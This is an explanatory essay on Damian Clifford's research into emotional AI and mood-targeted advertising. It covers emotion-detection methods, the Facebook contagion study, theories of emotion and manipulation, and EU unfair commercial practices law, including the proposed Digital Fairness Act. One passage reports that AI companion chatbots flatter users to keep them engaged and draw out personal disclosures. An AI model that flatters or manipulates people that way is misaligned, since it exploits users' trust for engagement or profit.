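# Damian Clifford on emotional AI, personalisation and the manipulation of consumers

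## Clifford's research and the use of emotion detection in advertising

Damian Clifford is a legal scholar who studies how consumer protection is affected when companies can detect, or think they can detect, how people feel. Advertisers have always appealed to emotion, and market researchers have measured it for decades. In the 2010s, phones, computers and online services began to give companies signs of users' moods in real time, so that companies could respond immediately. Clifford asks whether European Union law can cope with this, given that its consumer and data protection rules mostly assume that people are informed and choose rationally in their own interest.

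Clifford defended his doctorate at KU Leuven in Belgium in July 2019. He joined the Australian National University as a postdoctoral fellow in 2020 and became a senior lecturer there in 2021. Since September 2025 he has been an assistant professor at the London School of Economics. His LSE staff page lists three books and nearly thirty articles and chapters, many of them co-authored, on data protection, consumer law and the overlap between the two.

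### From cookies to emotions

The oldest item on that list is a 2014 article on targeted advertising and consent to cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise a returning browser. In 2016 Clifford published an article with Valerie Verdoodt and Eva Lievens on advergames (games that carry advertising) and their effect on children, his first paper with "emotions" in the title. The two topics are more closely related than they may seem, because both concern what a company may do with traces of behaviour that people leave without much thought.

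In his doctoral thesis, *The Legal Limits to the Monetisation of Online Emotions*, Clifford (2019) turned this into a general inquiry. Emotion monetisation is his term for using insights into people's emotions for commercial gain, chiefly in advertising and marketing. He confined the thesis to EU law and to dealings between businesses and consumers, and excluded political advertising and fake news. He ended by calling for discussion of which uses lawmakers should prohibit outright.

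A shorter treatment, *Citizen-consumers in a Personalised Galaxy* (2020), appeared as a chapter in the collection *Future Law*. The "citizen-consumer" is one person in two legal roles, as a citizen with rights, including privacy and data protection, and as a consumer whom the law protects from unfair sellers. An advertisement timed to a person's mood involves both roles because the advertiser needs information about her and wants her money. Clifford's 2024 book, *Data Protection Law and Emotion*, still uses emotional AI as its case study but examines more broadly how well data protection law works when emotions shape people's decisions.

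### How software infers an emotion

Emotional AI is technology that its makers claim can detect, classify and respond to people's emotions. The research field behind it, affective computing, takes its name from a 1995 report by Rosalind Picard of MIT. Most current systems use machine learning. Developers gather photographs, recordings or messages labelled with emotions, and the software adjusts a statistical model until its output fits those labels reasonably well. The model can then label a new face or sentence. According to *EU law and emotion data* (Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga, 2023), most systems use six "basic" emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) or some variation on them.

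Emotion detection systems use very different kinds of data. Face-reading systems often use the facial action coding system, a catalogue of visible facial movements. Voice systems analyse speech, and some call centres use them to prompt agents to show more empathy to callers who sound angry. Text systems analyse the sentiment of what people write. Other systems measure signals from the body, such as heart rate, blood pressure, skin conductance or the electrical activity of the brain. Systems can also use records of how people type, what they play or click on, and the associated metadata. This is the least conspicuous source, because it needs no camera or skin sensor, only a service that keeps records of its users.

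In each of these cases, the software relies on a statistical link between an outward sign and a label, and has no access to the feeling itself.

An advertiser can use an emotion label to decide when to show an advertisement, choose its content, or adjust an interface or a price. In an example from Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga, a platform shows someone a video-game advertisement because data about them indicate sadness. *Constitutional Challenges in the Emotional AI Era* (Valcke, Clifford and Dessers, 2021) describes a system at Piccadilly Lights, the large advertising screens in central London, that used cameras to estimate the age, sex and mood of passers-by until data collection ended in September 2018. The software inferred mood from whether people appeared to be frowning or laughing, and the operator used the results to choose what to display. A travel site might use a label to charge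 more to a customer whose behaviour suggests anxiety about getting a ticket.

Clifford particularly emphasises speed. Advertisers used to study volunteers' emotions in a laboratory and then design one campaign for everybody. In *Citizen-consumers in a Personalised Galaxy*, he argues that real-time detection on everyday devices is a more serious concern because the company can adapt its appeal to the individual, who can then buy with a click and no time to reflect.

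### The small step from service to advertising

Many uses of emotional AI have nothing to do with selling. A car can detect signs of road rage, a home can adjust its lighting to the mood of the people in it, and a health app can track a user's mood to support their well-being. Clifford describes the aims of health and road-safety uses as "morally above reproach", though he has reservations about how companies carry them out. But in his thesis he calls the move from such a feature to commercial exploitation of the same insights "a very small step technically-speaking", and he warns of function creep, in which data collected for one purpose gradually come to be used for others.

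Detecting the emotion is the hard and expensive part, because someone has to build the model, get it onto a device and persuade people to use it. After that, the company holds a stream of mood labels tied to users. Sending the labels to the system that selects advertisements takes little further engineering, and many of these companies already run such a system. Clifford's example is Google, which he points out is the largest online advertising company in the world. In 2017, Google announced that people in the United States who searched for depression could check whether they had its symptoms.

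The example is weaker than the argument it supports. The Google feature was a questionnaire in which users reported their own state, so no software had to infer it, and Clifford gives no evidence that Google used the answers to sell anything. The argument also concerns only technical ease. A company that could easily take the step may still hold back because the law forbids it or because customers would leave. Clifford does establish that the technology itself presents few obstacles, so restraint must come mainly from the law.

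### The Facebook examples

Two episodes at Facebook recur in this literature. The first is the emotional contagion experiment, which Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014). For one week in January 2012, the researchers altered the news feeds of 689,003 users. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, a textbook account of the study, one group saw fewer posts with negative words, another saw fewer with positive words, and the other two groups served for comparison. None of the users had consented to take part, and the study had no meaningful outside ethical oversight.

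The researchers then counted emotional words in what the users wrote. People who saw less positive material used more negative words, and people who saw less negative material used more positive ones, as Segelken and Shackford (2014) reported in *'Emotional contagion' sweeps Facebook*. *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood Manipulation Experiment* puts the effect at as little as a tenth of a percent, which is very small. The researchers had already argued that even an effect size of d = 0.001, a gap between groups of one thousandth of a standard deviation, is "not negligible" on a network of Facebook's size. Both points are fair. Pew Research Center noted that with so many participants, even tiny differences pass the usual tests of statistical significance, which doesn't guarantee that they matter.

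The experiment provides only limited evidence about advertising. It measured words, which are an imperfect guide to feelings, and did not involve detecting and exploiting a particular user's mood or measuring purchases. But it does show that a platform could slightly shift emotional expression across a huge population without people knowing.

The second episode is closer to Clifford's subject. In May 2017 the *Guardian* reported, from a leaked document, that Facebook had told advertisers it could identify teenagers who felt "insecure" or "worthless". Facebook denied that it offered tools to target people by their emotional state. *Citizen-consumers in a Personalised Galaxy* lists the episode as "the targeting of insecure youths", whereas Valcke and colleagues write more carefully of data suggesting that Facebook had offered advertisers this ability. The careful wording is better because Facebook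 could have told advertisers about the capability without any advertisements being run with it. Telling them does show, however, that somebody at the company thought they would be interested.

### Evidence of commercial use

Relying on the media scholar Andrew McStay, Clifford wrote that companies were not generally using emotional insights in programmatic advertising, the automated buying and selling of advertising space, and that "there is no market for data sets on emotions". He did find that entertainment services used emotion as a cue for recommending content. He also pointed to Facebook patents on detecting emotion from messages, selfies and phone or laptop cameras.

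A few years later there was more evidence, though much of it still concerned what companies could do. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga wrote in 2023 that the online advertising industry was using emotion data under names such as "dynamic emotional targeting" and "emotion analytics". Their product examples are Amazon's Halo wristband and two patents, one for a Spotify voice assistant and one that would let Amazon's Alexa recognise a user's emotional state. A patent shows that a company has thought about a method and wants to stop rivals from using it, but many patents never become products.

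Chatbots could give advertisers another way to detect emotion, since people talk to them. According to *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), a study of chatbots that act as a friend or partner, human-like agents lead consumers to treat machines as social beings and to disclose more about themselves. Chatbots can also tailor messages to a person's psychological profile, and some flatter their users, which keeps them engaged. All of this would be useful to an advertiser who wanted to act on mood, but it does not show that any business sells advertising space according to a user's mood.

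### The dispute over accuracy

An obvious objection is that the technology may not work. *Citizen-consumers in a Personalised Galaxy* cites *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), in which the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four co-authors challenged the inference from facial movements to emotions. Clifford places accuracy outside the scope of the chapter but replies briefly. He argues that the critics object to research that sorts faces into a few fixed categories and neglects context and richer measurements, but do not rule out automated detection as such. He also thinks the legal concerns remain despite their criticism.

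The first reply may be right about the future, but it does not help much with products that use the fixed categories now. The second combines harms that need to be considered separately. If a system labels people no better than chance, an advertiser who relies on it is in effect picking moments at random, and the special threat of an appeal fitted to someone's real mood mostly disappears. But the company still monitors the person and holds a false record of their inner life, which it may act on. The accuracy objection therefore weakens the argument about manipulation more than the argument about data.

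Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga cite a test of eight commercial face classifiers whose recognition rates ranged from 48% to 62%. All eight did worse on spontaneous expressions than on posed ones. They also cite a large review which concluded that facial movements do not reliably signal particular emotions across contexts, people and cultures. Researchers had mostly tested voice analysis on clean laboratory recordings, and compression and background noise significantly reduce its accuracy. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates on video, stopped analysing candidates' facial expressions.

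These figures predate the present generation of AI models, but even so they would not necessarily deter an advertiser. Random guessing among six emotions would be right about 17% of the time, so a classifier that is right 50% of the time does much better than chance. Mislabelling half of all cases would be unacceptable at a border post or in a job interview, but it may be tolerable in advertising, because a wasted advertisement costs very little and the advertiser only has to do better on average than before. However, the figures do not show that labels of this quality increase sales.

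Clifford's wording has grown more guarded. In the thesis, emotional AI meant technologies "capable of" detecting emotions. In the 2021 chapter with Peggy Valcke and Viltė Kristina Dessers, they "are claimed to be capable" of it. HKU's announcement of a talk he gave in February 2023, *Data Protection and (In)accuracy* (2023), describes them only as aiming to detect emotions. In that talk, Clifford addressed a question the 2020 chapter had set aside, which was how data protection law should understand an incorrect inference about a person.

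### A hypothetical case: the music app

The following hypothetical case does not come from Clifford. A man uses the free version of a music app. The app logs what he plays and when, but has no access to his camera, microphone or any sensor on his body. For several nights in a row he plays slow, melancholy songs after midnight, often repeating the same one. The app infers from this pattern that he is sad. It already uses such labels to pick the next song.

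Tonight it also uses the label to time an offer. While the song is still playing, it offers him a year's subscription at the normal price. The app has his card details, and he buys it with one click. Every statement in the offer is true. When he opened his account, he accepted a notice that the company uses listening history to "personalise" its service and offers. The notice does not mention mood, and nothing on the screen explains why the offer has appeared now. The company never asks him how he feels, so it does not know whether the inference was right.

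## Emotion, rational choice and manipulation

The man with the music app wanted the subscription, at least at the moment he clicked. To show that something went wrong, Clifford needs an argument that connects the timing of the offer to a failure of legal protection. That argument runs through his thesis and through the chapter he wrote for Edwards, Schafer and Harbinja's *Future Law*. Put as a list, it has five premises and a conclusion:

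1. Emotions shape people's decisions.
2. Their effects are partly predictable.
3. Companies can now detect emotions and act on them in real time.
4. Companies have a financial incentive to do so.
5. The law protects consumers' choices on the assumption that informed people choose rationally.
6. So the protection may fail when a company fits its appeal to a person's emotions.

Doubts about the software's accuracy weaken the claim about detection but do not refute it. The argument has a more serious gap, because emotions can influence a decision without impairing it, as when fear keeps someone off thin ice. The conclusion follows only if a company that steers someone's choice through their emotions makes that choice less their own, or worse for them, than it would otherwise have been. Whether it does depends partly on what an emotion is.

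### Two views of emotion

Clifford takes two opposing views of emotion from an article on criminal law by the legal scholar Dan Kahan and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. On the mechanistic view, an emotion is a surge or impulse that pushes a person to act and involves little or no thought, so it makes no sense to call it mistaken. On the evaluative view, an emotion contains a judgement about what matters to us. Fear, for example, includes the belief that something we care about is in danger, so it can be right or wrong.

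Clifford sides with the evaluative view, which he thinks recent psychology and neuroscience support. The mechanistic view would make his case easy to argue, because a company that triggered an emotion would be doing something close to physically pushing the customer. It also fits the way emotions feel, since they seem to come over people from outside.

Anyone who holds that emotions are judgements has to explain why they feel so unlike calm thought. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux complained that theories of this kind turn emotions into "cold, lifeless states of mind". Nussbaum argues that emotions feel urgent because they concern our most important goals and projects. She adds that the judgement need not be conscious. People act on countless beliefs about where things are or what causes what without noticing that they do. She requires only that cognition involve receiving and processing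 information.

This definition is so wide that a thermostat nearly meets it. We can therefore infer little about how much control people have over their emotions from calling those emotions "cognitive" in this sense. Clifford concedes that there are "clear issues" with such a broad reading.

The legal scholar Jeremy Blumenthal raises a different objection, that Nussbaum neglects how emotions affect decisions because she treats them as cognitions. Clifford answers that her account allows for people losing control under the influence of an emotion, and that it is meant to explain how the emotion arises, not whether the resulting action is sensible. This is fair to Nussbaum, but it leaves much of Blumenthal's objection unanswered, because a theory can allow for loss of control without predicting when it will happen or in which direction it will influence a choice.

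### What "rational" means

Clifford's answer to Blumenthal relies on a distinction from Eimear Spain, who writes about emotion in criminal law. An emotion can be rational in the sense that it arises from reasons, or in the sense that it is justified because the beliefs and values behind it are sound. Nussbaum borrows an example from Aristotle of a man who gets angry with people for forgetting his name. His anger arises from a reason, but the slight is too small to justify it.

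Clifford adds that whether the resulting choice is a good one is a separate question. Suppose the man with the music app is sad because his father has died. His sadness arises from a reason and is entirely justified, but buying a year's subscription may still be a poor decision, or a good one if he listens every night.

The legal scholar Eric Posner uses a similar idea to defend rational choice theory, the view that people choose what best serves their own preferences. He argues that angry people still act consistently, given the temporary preferences and beliefs that come with anger. He adds that people know their own tempers and can avoid situations that set them off. Clifford replies that, according to research, people can usually predict whether they will feel good or bad, but misjudge how strongly and for how long.

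The music app adds a difficulty that Posner's account doesn't cover. A man who knows he spends money when he is sad can stay out of the shops, but he can't easily avoid an offer that appears because he is sad, in an app he opened for comfort, especially if he doesn't know why it appeared.

### How feelings carry over into choices

For evidence on emotions and decisions, Clifford cites Lerner, Li and colleagues' *Emotion and Decision Making* (2014), a review of some 35 years of research. They separate integral emotions, which arise from the decision itself, from incidental emotions, which arise from something else and carry over into it. When someone is considering a risky investment, anxiety about the risk is integral, while anger left over from a traffic jam is incidental.

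Integral emotions often help people make decisions. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex is a part of the brain that helps to combine emotion with thought. In experiments, patients with damage to this area repeatedly chose a riskier financial option over a safer one, even to the point of bankruptcy, although they understood that it was the worse choice. Measurements of their skin's electrical activity suggested that they lacked the warning signals that make other people wary. This is strong evidence that emotions shape decisions, and it also shows that people would not choose better without them. Integral emotions can also mislead, as when someone who is afraid of flying drives instead, which is far more dangerous over the same distance.

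Incidental emotions are harder to defend, because they have nothing to do with the choice. In an early experiment, Johnson and Tversky (1983) gave people newspaper stories that put them in a good or bad mood, then asked them to estimate how many people die from various causes, such as heart disease. Those who had read the negative stories gave more pessimistic estimates. The effect was the same whether or not the story resembled the cause of death, which suggests that the mood was responsible rather than the information in the story. According to Lerner and colleagues, people are typically unaware that emotions carry over in this way.

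Early researchers sorted emotions by valence, meaning whether they are positive or negative. They expected people in bad moods to judge pessimistically and people in good moods to judge optimistically. Later experiments showed why valence predicts choices poorly. When Lerner and Keltner made people feel either fear or anger, the fearful people became more pessimistic about risk and the angry people became more optimistic. Both emotions are negative, but anger comes with a sense of certainty and control that fear lacks. Anger also differs from sadness, in that angry people tend to hold individuals responsible for how things turn out, while sad people tend to blame fate or circumstances.

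This research gives no clear prediction for the man with the music app. Clifford reports in the *Future Law* chapter that people in good moods are generally easier to persuade than people in bad ones, because they rely more on mental shortcuts. If so, the app may have made its offer at a bad moment. But Clifford warns that valence is an unreliable guide, and the experiments on specific emotions don't settle the matter either, because they measured estimates of risk and judgements of responsibility, not purchases. It is also unclear which kind of emotion is involved. If the man's sadness comes from a bereavement, it is incidental to whether a subscription is good value. But he is also taking comfort in the music, which affects what the subscription is worth to him.

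The research is therefore stronger evidence that emotions affect decisions than that any particular sales tactic works. Lerner and colleagues call emotions "predictable drivers" of decisions, but they also describe the field as in its infancy, with few definitive conclusions. Clifford is cautious too, and says that any influence of emotion on decisions is a matter of probability.

However, a company could manage without a theory. The music app could make the same offer to thousands of users at different times and count the sales. If people who listened to sad songs late at night bought more, the company could predict sales well enough for its purposes, even if it was wrong about what those people felt.

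Yip and Côté (2013) found that leftover anxiety had less effect on the risk estimates of people who were good at understanding emotions once the researchers told them where the anxiety came from. An app that hides its reason for making an offer removes a cue that might have helped at least some users.

### Why companies would exploit emotion

The claim about incentives comes from Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar, who introduced the theory of market manipulation in 1999. By then, behavioural economists had found in many experiments that people depart from rational choice in predictable ways, for example by being too optimistic or by giving losses more weight than equal gains. Hanson and Kysar argued that companies will exploit these departures because doing so is profitable.

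Their theory also offers a reply to a common criticism of behavioural economics, that its followers collect striking errors and ignore the times people choose sensibly. Even if that is true of the researchers, sellers have no reason to be balanced and will look for the errors that raise sales.

Ryan Calo's *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014) extended the theory to online trade. Companies now keep detailed records of their customers, design everything that customers see, and can choose when to approach them instead of waiting for them to enter a shop. A shop that prices its goods at £9.99 tries to exploit a weakness that most people share, whereas an online seller with enough data can search for the weaknesses of one person.

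Timing matters when companies exploit emotion, because a mood can pass in an hour, whereas a tendency to be too optimistic may last for years. A company has to know when the mood occurs, or it might try to produce the mood itself. Citing Facebook's emotional contagion experiment, Clifford suggests that companies could move consumers into whichever emotional state best suits a sale. This remains speculative, since the effect in that experiment was tiny.

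Emotion also makes it harder to say what has gone wrong. An account of cognitive bias compares what people chose with what they would have chosen without the error. But if emotions play a part in all decisions, there is no emotion-free version of the man to compare him with. The thesis suggests asking whether a consumer would have chosen differently in another mood, or in a neutral one. That test would include far too many choices, since people might not have proposed marriage or given to charity in a different mood either. A footnote in the thesis contains a more useful test, which is whether the person would want to change the choice after learning the facts. If the man found out why the offer had appeared and did not mind, it would be hard to say that the app had wronged him by making it. Clifford's concern would be much easier to justify if the man felt used and wanted his money back.

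To show that emotional appeals get around people's reasoning, the thesis quotes the historian Avner Offer, who treats the popularity of exaggerated claims in advertising as evidence that they work. But in the same passage, Offer observes that advertisers can't risk giving up such claims, effective or not, for fear of losing ground to competitors. Companies could have the same incentive to use emotional AI, but that incentive wouldn't prove that it works.

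### Autonomy and the "functional fiction"

The law's treatment of exaggeration illustrates its assumption that consumers are rational. In an example that Clifford cites, a baker may normally advertise "the tastiest pie in the world", because taste is subjective and buyers recognise the boast. But advertising "the cheapest pie in town" is risky, because anyone can check the price. The law tests for false or missing facts and mostly does not regulate appeals to emotion. Every statement in the music app's offer was true, so the offer might pass this test.

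Clifford thinks the assumption is false but wants to keep it. Following the legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy, he calls legal rationality a "functional fiction", meaning something untrue that the law has to presuppose to work. Similarly, the law presumes that everyone knows it. Nobody does, but courts could hardly operate if ignorance were always an excuse.

Clifford fears that without the fiction that consumers choose rationally, the law would have to treat them as unable to choose for themselves, and the state would decide what was good for them. Legislators have emotions too, so they might not choose any better. He therefore rejects the "emotion realism" of David Arkush, who wants lawmakers to study what really makes people happy, then promote some influences on their decisions and mute others. This is a good argument against replacing the assumption everywhere, but a much weaker one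 against making exceptions to it. Clifford favours small, cautious changes, and he agrees with Arkush that lawmakers should look again at advertising.

If rationality is a fiction, psychologists can't refute it by showing that people are emotional, as they were long before anyone wrote the rules. But the fiction could stop working if companies become able to regularly exploit the difference between the imaginary rational consumer and the real one, because giving consumers accurate information would then no longer protect them. Clifford's argument therefore relies much more on the claims about detection and incentives than on the general point that emotions affect choices.

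Clifford thinks the purpose of the fiction is to protect autonomy. He relies on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who described the autonomous person in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) as "a (part) author of his own life". Such a person needs adequate mental abilities, a sufficient range of options, and independence from the will of others. Raz doesn't require people to choose wisely, and Clifford adopts a reading in which autonomy includes the freedom to be irrational. Raz also thinks the state may have to act so that people have real choices.

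This suits Clifford because he can object to a company's interference without claiming that the customer ought to have been coldly rational. The man may buy music on a sad whim if the whim is his own. But Raz was writing about whole lives, which people shape through many successive decisions, and one subscription makes very little difference to whether someone is the author of his life. Clifford responds by looking at society as a whole, where he expects widespread emotional targeting to have an appreciable effect. He may well be right, but this is a prediction, and he acknowledges that the impact of advertising has always been hard to measure.

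### Where persuasion ends

The main difficulty for Clifford is that nearly all advertising appeals to emotion. Perfume companies sell romance and insurers sell relief from fear, and few people think that either should be illegal. If using emotion to sell were enough to violate autonomy, almost all advertising would violate it, so Clifford needs a way to tell manipulation from ordinary persuasion.

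In the thesis, Clifford defines manipulation as disabling people's capacity to choose even when they are trying to make what they think is the correct decision. By this standard, the music app did not manipulate the man, because he could have dismissed the offer. Clifford thinks people are unlikely to lose their capacity to choose in this way. He says that even a company that knew a consumer's mood perfectly could not mould that person at will, and that the reason for a mood matters at least as much as the mood itself. But most of the practices that worry him would not count as manipulation under such a strict definition either.

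In *From knowing too little to knowing too much*, the philosopher Lydia Farina uses a broader definition, borrowed from Michael Klenk. On this view, manipulation occurs when an injustice causes someone to have beliefs, desires or emotions they would not otherwise have. The injustice is that the person is kept from knowing the real reasons behind the influence. Her example is Othello, who becomes jealous because Iago lies to him and hides his own motives. Manipulation need not be intentional, since carelessness can also keep someone from knowing these reasons.

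The music app comes much closer to manipulation on this account. It concealed why the offer appeared when it did, and the man may have wanted the subscription only because of that timing. The case is still hard, because he would have been sad anyway and might have bought the subscription even if the app had shown him the reason for the timing. The definition also has an awkward consequence. If the app had displayed the message "You seem sad tonight, so here is an offer", the concealment would be gone, but the company would still be trying to profit from his sadness.

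Clifford turns to the literature on nudges, which are ways of presenting choices that influence people without removing any options. The legal scholar Baldwin (2014) classifies nudges into three degrees. Some help people to think, others use an existing weakness to influence a decision, and the strongest block reflection altogether. The music app's offer seems to belong in the middle group. Unfortunately, most advertising belongs there too, and Clifford notes that the boundary between the middle group and the strongest may be a matter of degree. In both the thesis and the *Future Law* chapter, he leaves the exact boundary to further interdisciplinary research.

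The music-app case would be easier to judge if the company had found that people buy more after an hour of sad music, and chose songs to keep the man sad until the offer appeared. He could still say no, so Clifford's strict definition would probably not apply. But the company would now be causing his sadness as well as using it, for a reason it had hidden from him, and on Farina's account that would be manipulation.

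## Whether unfair commercial practices law covers emotional personalisation

A court would judge the music app's offer under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), a 2005 EU law that bans misleading, aggressive and otherwise unfair practices towards consumers, and would not have to settle what manipulation is. The directive covers almost anything a business does to promote or sell a product, so it applies to personalised offers, though its drafters had other sales methods in mind. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the directive, acknowledges that the framework predates personalisation and subscription-based digital services.

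The directive contains four tests, which run from specific to general. A court first checks a blacklist of practices that are always unfair. It then asks whether the practice is misleading and whether it is aggressive. If the practice is neither, it may still be unfair under a general clause.

### The blacklist and misleading practices

Nobody has to prove that a blacklisted practice influenced anyone. Many entries on the blacklist concern lies, such as a false claim that an offer is about to end. But one entry forbids traders to tell a customer explicitly that the trader's job or livelihood depends on the sale, even if this is true. EU law therefore already bans at least one honest appeal to emotion, in this case pity. That ban is easy to apply because an inspector can recognise the forbidden statement. The music app's offer matches no entry, and it would be hard to write one for an offer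 that is objectionable only because of its timing.

A practice is misleading if it either contains false information or deceives the average consumer with correct facts, and is likely to lead to a decision the consumer would not otherwise have made. The deception can concern the trader's motives as well as the product or its price. If the app had told the man that it picked him at random, it would probably have broken this rule, but it gave no reason for picking him.

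A trader can also mislead by leaving out information that the average consumer needs to make an informed decision. The man knew what he was buying, for how long and at what price. It is less clear whether he also needed to know why the offer appeared when it did. Yip and Côté's experiment on leftover anxiety suggests that some people would benefit from an explanation. However, the directive's list of what an offer must include covers things like the product's main features, the price and the trader's identity, but not the reason for the offer. A court could go beyond the list, but that would be a new development in the law.

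The rules are a little stricter about prices. The separate Consumer Rights Directive requires online sellers to tell customers when a price has been personalised by automated decision-making. The travel site that charges anxious customers more would have to disclose that the price was personalised, but not that anxiety was the reason.

Clifford has also worked with Verdoodt on advertising mixed into games, articles or social media posts. EU law requires advertising to be recognisable, on the theory that people are more sceptical of a message when they know it is advertising. A label may not do much for a child who is absorbed in a game. It would also be useless in the music app, because the man already knew he was looking at an offer. He did not know that the company had used his apparent sadness to time it, and the recognition rule does not cover that.

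### Aggressive practices

A practice is aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence, significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice, and is likely to lead them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. Of the three, only undue influence could plausibly cover emotional personalisation. It means exploiting a position of power to put pressure on a consumer, even without force or threats, in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision.

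Among other factors, courts must consider the timing of the practice and whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. These two factors seem particularly relevant to emotional targeting. If the app had worked out that the man's father had just died and had used this to sell to him, a regulator would have a reasonable case.

The case is weak on these facts. The company has power over the man because it knows things about him and controls what he sees, but he could dismiss the offer, and there is little sign of pressure. In *Orange Polska* (2019), which concerned customers who had to sign a telephone contract while the courier waited, the EU Court of Justice described undue influence as the "forced conditioning of the consumer's will". The Court held that the courier's presence was not aggressive in itself, but could become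 so if he added pressure, for example by warning that any delay would mean worse terms. By the same reasoning, showing an offer on a screen probably isn't aggressive in itself. The case would be stronger if the company repeated the offer through the night.

### The general clause

A practice breaches the general clause if it meets two conditions. It must fall short of professional diligence, which is the skill and care that a trader can reasonably be expected to show in line with honest market practice or good faith. It must also materially distort consumers' behaviour, or be likely to. That means appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently than they otherwise would.

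The company could not satisfy the first condition just by showing that its competitors do the same, because the standard is *honest* practice. A regulator could argue that an honest trader does not secretly wait until its customers are sad. Any breach of data protection law would strengthen that argument.

The second condition is harder to establish. Suppose the app labels 2,000 users sad, then makes the offer to a random half of them immediately and to the other half the following afternoon. If 30 people in the first group buy and 20 in the second, that is decent evidence that the timing produced about ten extra sales. The company may well have real figures like these, because companies run such tests to decide what works. But the figures would not show that the timing impaired anybody's ability to make an informed decision, since a shop also sells more umbrellas when it moves them to the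 door in the rain.

A second difficulty is that 970 of the 1,000 people who got the offer while apparently sad did not buy. Anyone who took the word "average" literally would conclude that the average consumer was unaffected.

### An average of people who see different offers

The average consumer in EU law is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. The directive's preamble states that this is not a statistical test, so the 970 refusals would not decide the case. Judges decide for themselves how such a person would typically react. This raises the difficulty that interests Clifford, because the judge has to imagine a fairly careful person and ask whether a well-timed offer would sway him.

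Clifford gives this question its own section in the thesis, next to one on puffery, the legal name for boasts such as the baker's "tastiest pie". The directive expressly protects the "common and legitimate" practice of making exaggerated statements. This protection and the directive's consumer benchmark both assume that consumers are careful people who discount boasts. If they are, a boast does no harm, and neither does a sad song before a sales offer. On this view, the law permits an appeal to emotion because it already assumes that the appeal does not work on the benchmark consumer.

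That criticism describes the benchmark accurately, but the directive adjusts the benchmark when a trader directs a practice at a particular group. The test is then the practice's effect on the average member of that group. The music app has created such a group by selecting users it labels sad. A court could therefore ask how a reasonably careful person who is sad and alone after midnight would respond, without having to classify that person as vulnerable.

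In its 2021 guidance on the directive, the Commission went further, taking the view that authorities can adapt the benchmark to the people targeted and, when a practice is highly personalised, even apply it from the perspective of a single person. This answers the objection that an average makes no sense when everyone sees a different offer. A trader that chose the target can't fairly complain that the standard is unpredictable. But the guidance does not bind courts, and a benchmark of one person is no longer an average in any ordinary sense.

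The Court of Justice addressed the rationality of the average consumer in *Compass Banca* (2024). The Italian competition authority had objected to a lender selling personal loans together with unrelated insurance. One concern was framing, where people choose differently depending on how the options are presented. The Court kept the usual definition of the average consumer, but added that this definition does not rule out that constraints such as cognitive biases can impair a person's ability to decide.

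The ruling gives Clifford's position some support. A company can no longer argue that bias is irrelevant because the average consumer has none. The words "such as" also leave room for emotion, although the Court was not considering it. But the Court did not treat the joint offer as unfair in all circumstances. A regulator can now rely on bias, but it must still show that the particular practice would distort the behaviour of a reasonably careful person, and the ruling does not make that much easier.

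The ruling on remedies may matter more for emotional targeting. The Court accepted that an authority that finds a practice unfair can require the trader to leave a reasonable time for reflection between the two signatures, unless a less restrictive measure would work as well. A delay is an obvious response to Clifford's worry about one-click purchases, and it avoids a dispute about what the consumer felt.

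### Whether a passing mood is a vulnerability

The directive has a separate rule for people who are particularly vulnerable to a practice because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". If a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group of such people, and the trader could reasonably have foreseen this, the test is its effect on the average member of that group. Read literally, the rule does not help the man with the music app, because he is an adult with no illness and his sadness does not make him credulous.

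The Commission's 2021 guidance treats the list as a set of examples and describes vulnerability as dynamic and situational. In one illustration, a trader learns that a teenager is in a vulnerable mood because of events in their personal life and uses this to time emotional advertisements. According to the guidance, exploiting such information could amount to undue influence. The scenario closely resembles what the leaked Facebook document suggested in 2017.

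Together, these sources provide the best case for thinking that existing law can cover emotional personalisation. The directive already lets a court consider the targeted group, the timing and the exploitation of misfortune. The Commission has applied those rules to moods, and the Court has accepted that careful consumers have biases. Broad language also helps when sales methods change faster than legislation. Emotional AI could hardly have appeared on a blacklist written in 2005, but a general clause can apply to a practice without naming it.

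This is convincing for the teenager and much less so for the man, since the example combines youth, personal trouble and emotional content. Without all three, we are left with an adult in a low mood who gets a plain offer at the normal price. If that made someone vulnerable, nearly everyone would be vulnerable at some time on most days. Natali Helberger and her co-authors accept something like this conclusion, arguing that vulnerability is the normal condition online because companies can observe people and adapt to them. But a special rule for vulnerable people is of little use once it covers everybody, so their argument supports changing the general rule.

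Enforcement is also a problem. Clifford's thesis discusses these rules as *ex post* protections, meaning that they operate after the practice has begun. Somebody has to notice the practice before the rules can be enforced. The man has no reason to complain because nothing on his screen looks wrong, and the evidence about the timing is on the company's servers.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would keep and change

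On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed to replace the UCPD with a regulation, the Digital Fairness Act. It would keep the general clause, the rules on misleading and aggressive practices and the existing blacklist. Because a regulation applies directly in every member state, it would replace 27 national versions of the directive. The Commission could also enforce the rules itself in some cross-border cases, with fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, as Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) reported. Enforcement by the Commission could help with the problem of evidence, since few national consumer authorities can match the resources of the largest platforms.

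The most interesting change for Clifford's argument is to the vulnerability rule. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that under Article 5(3) people could be vulnerable because they are disabled, very young or old, or credulous, or because of a misfortune or other circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". The drafters took this last ground from the existing factors for aggressive practices. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026), Sibony, Esposito and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances, not just membership of a category, can make someone vulnerable. Anne-Lise Sibony has written with Clifford on unlawful personalisation.

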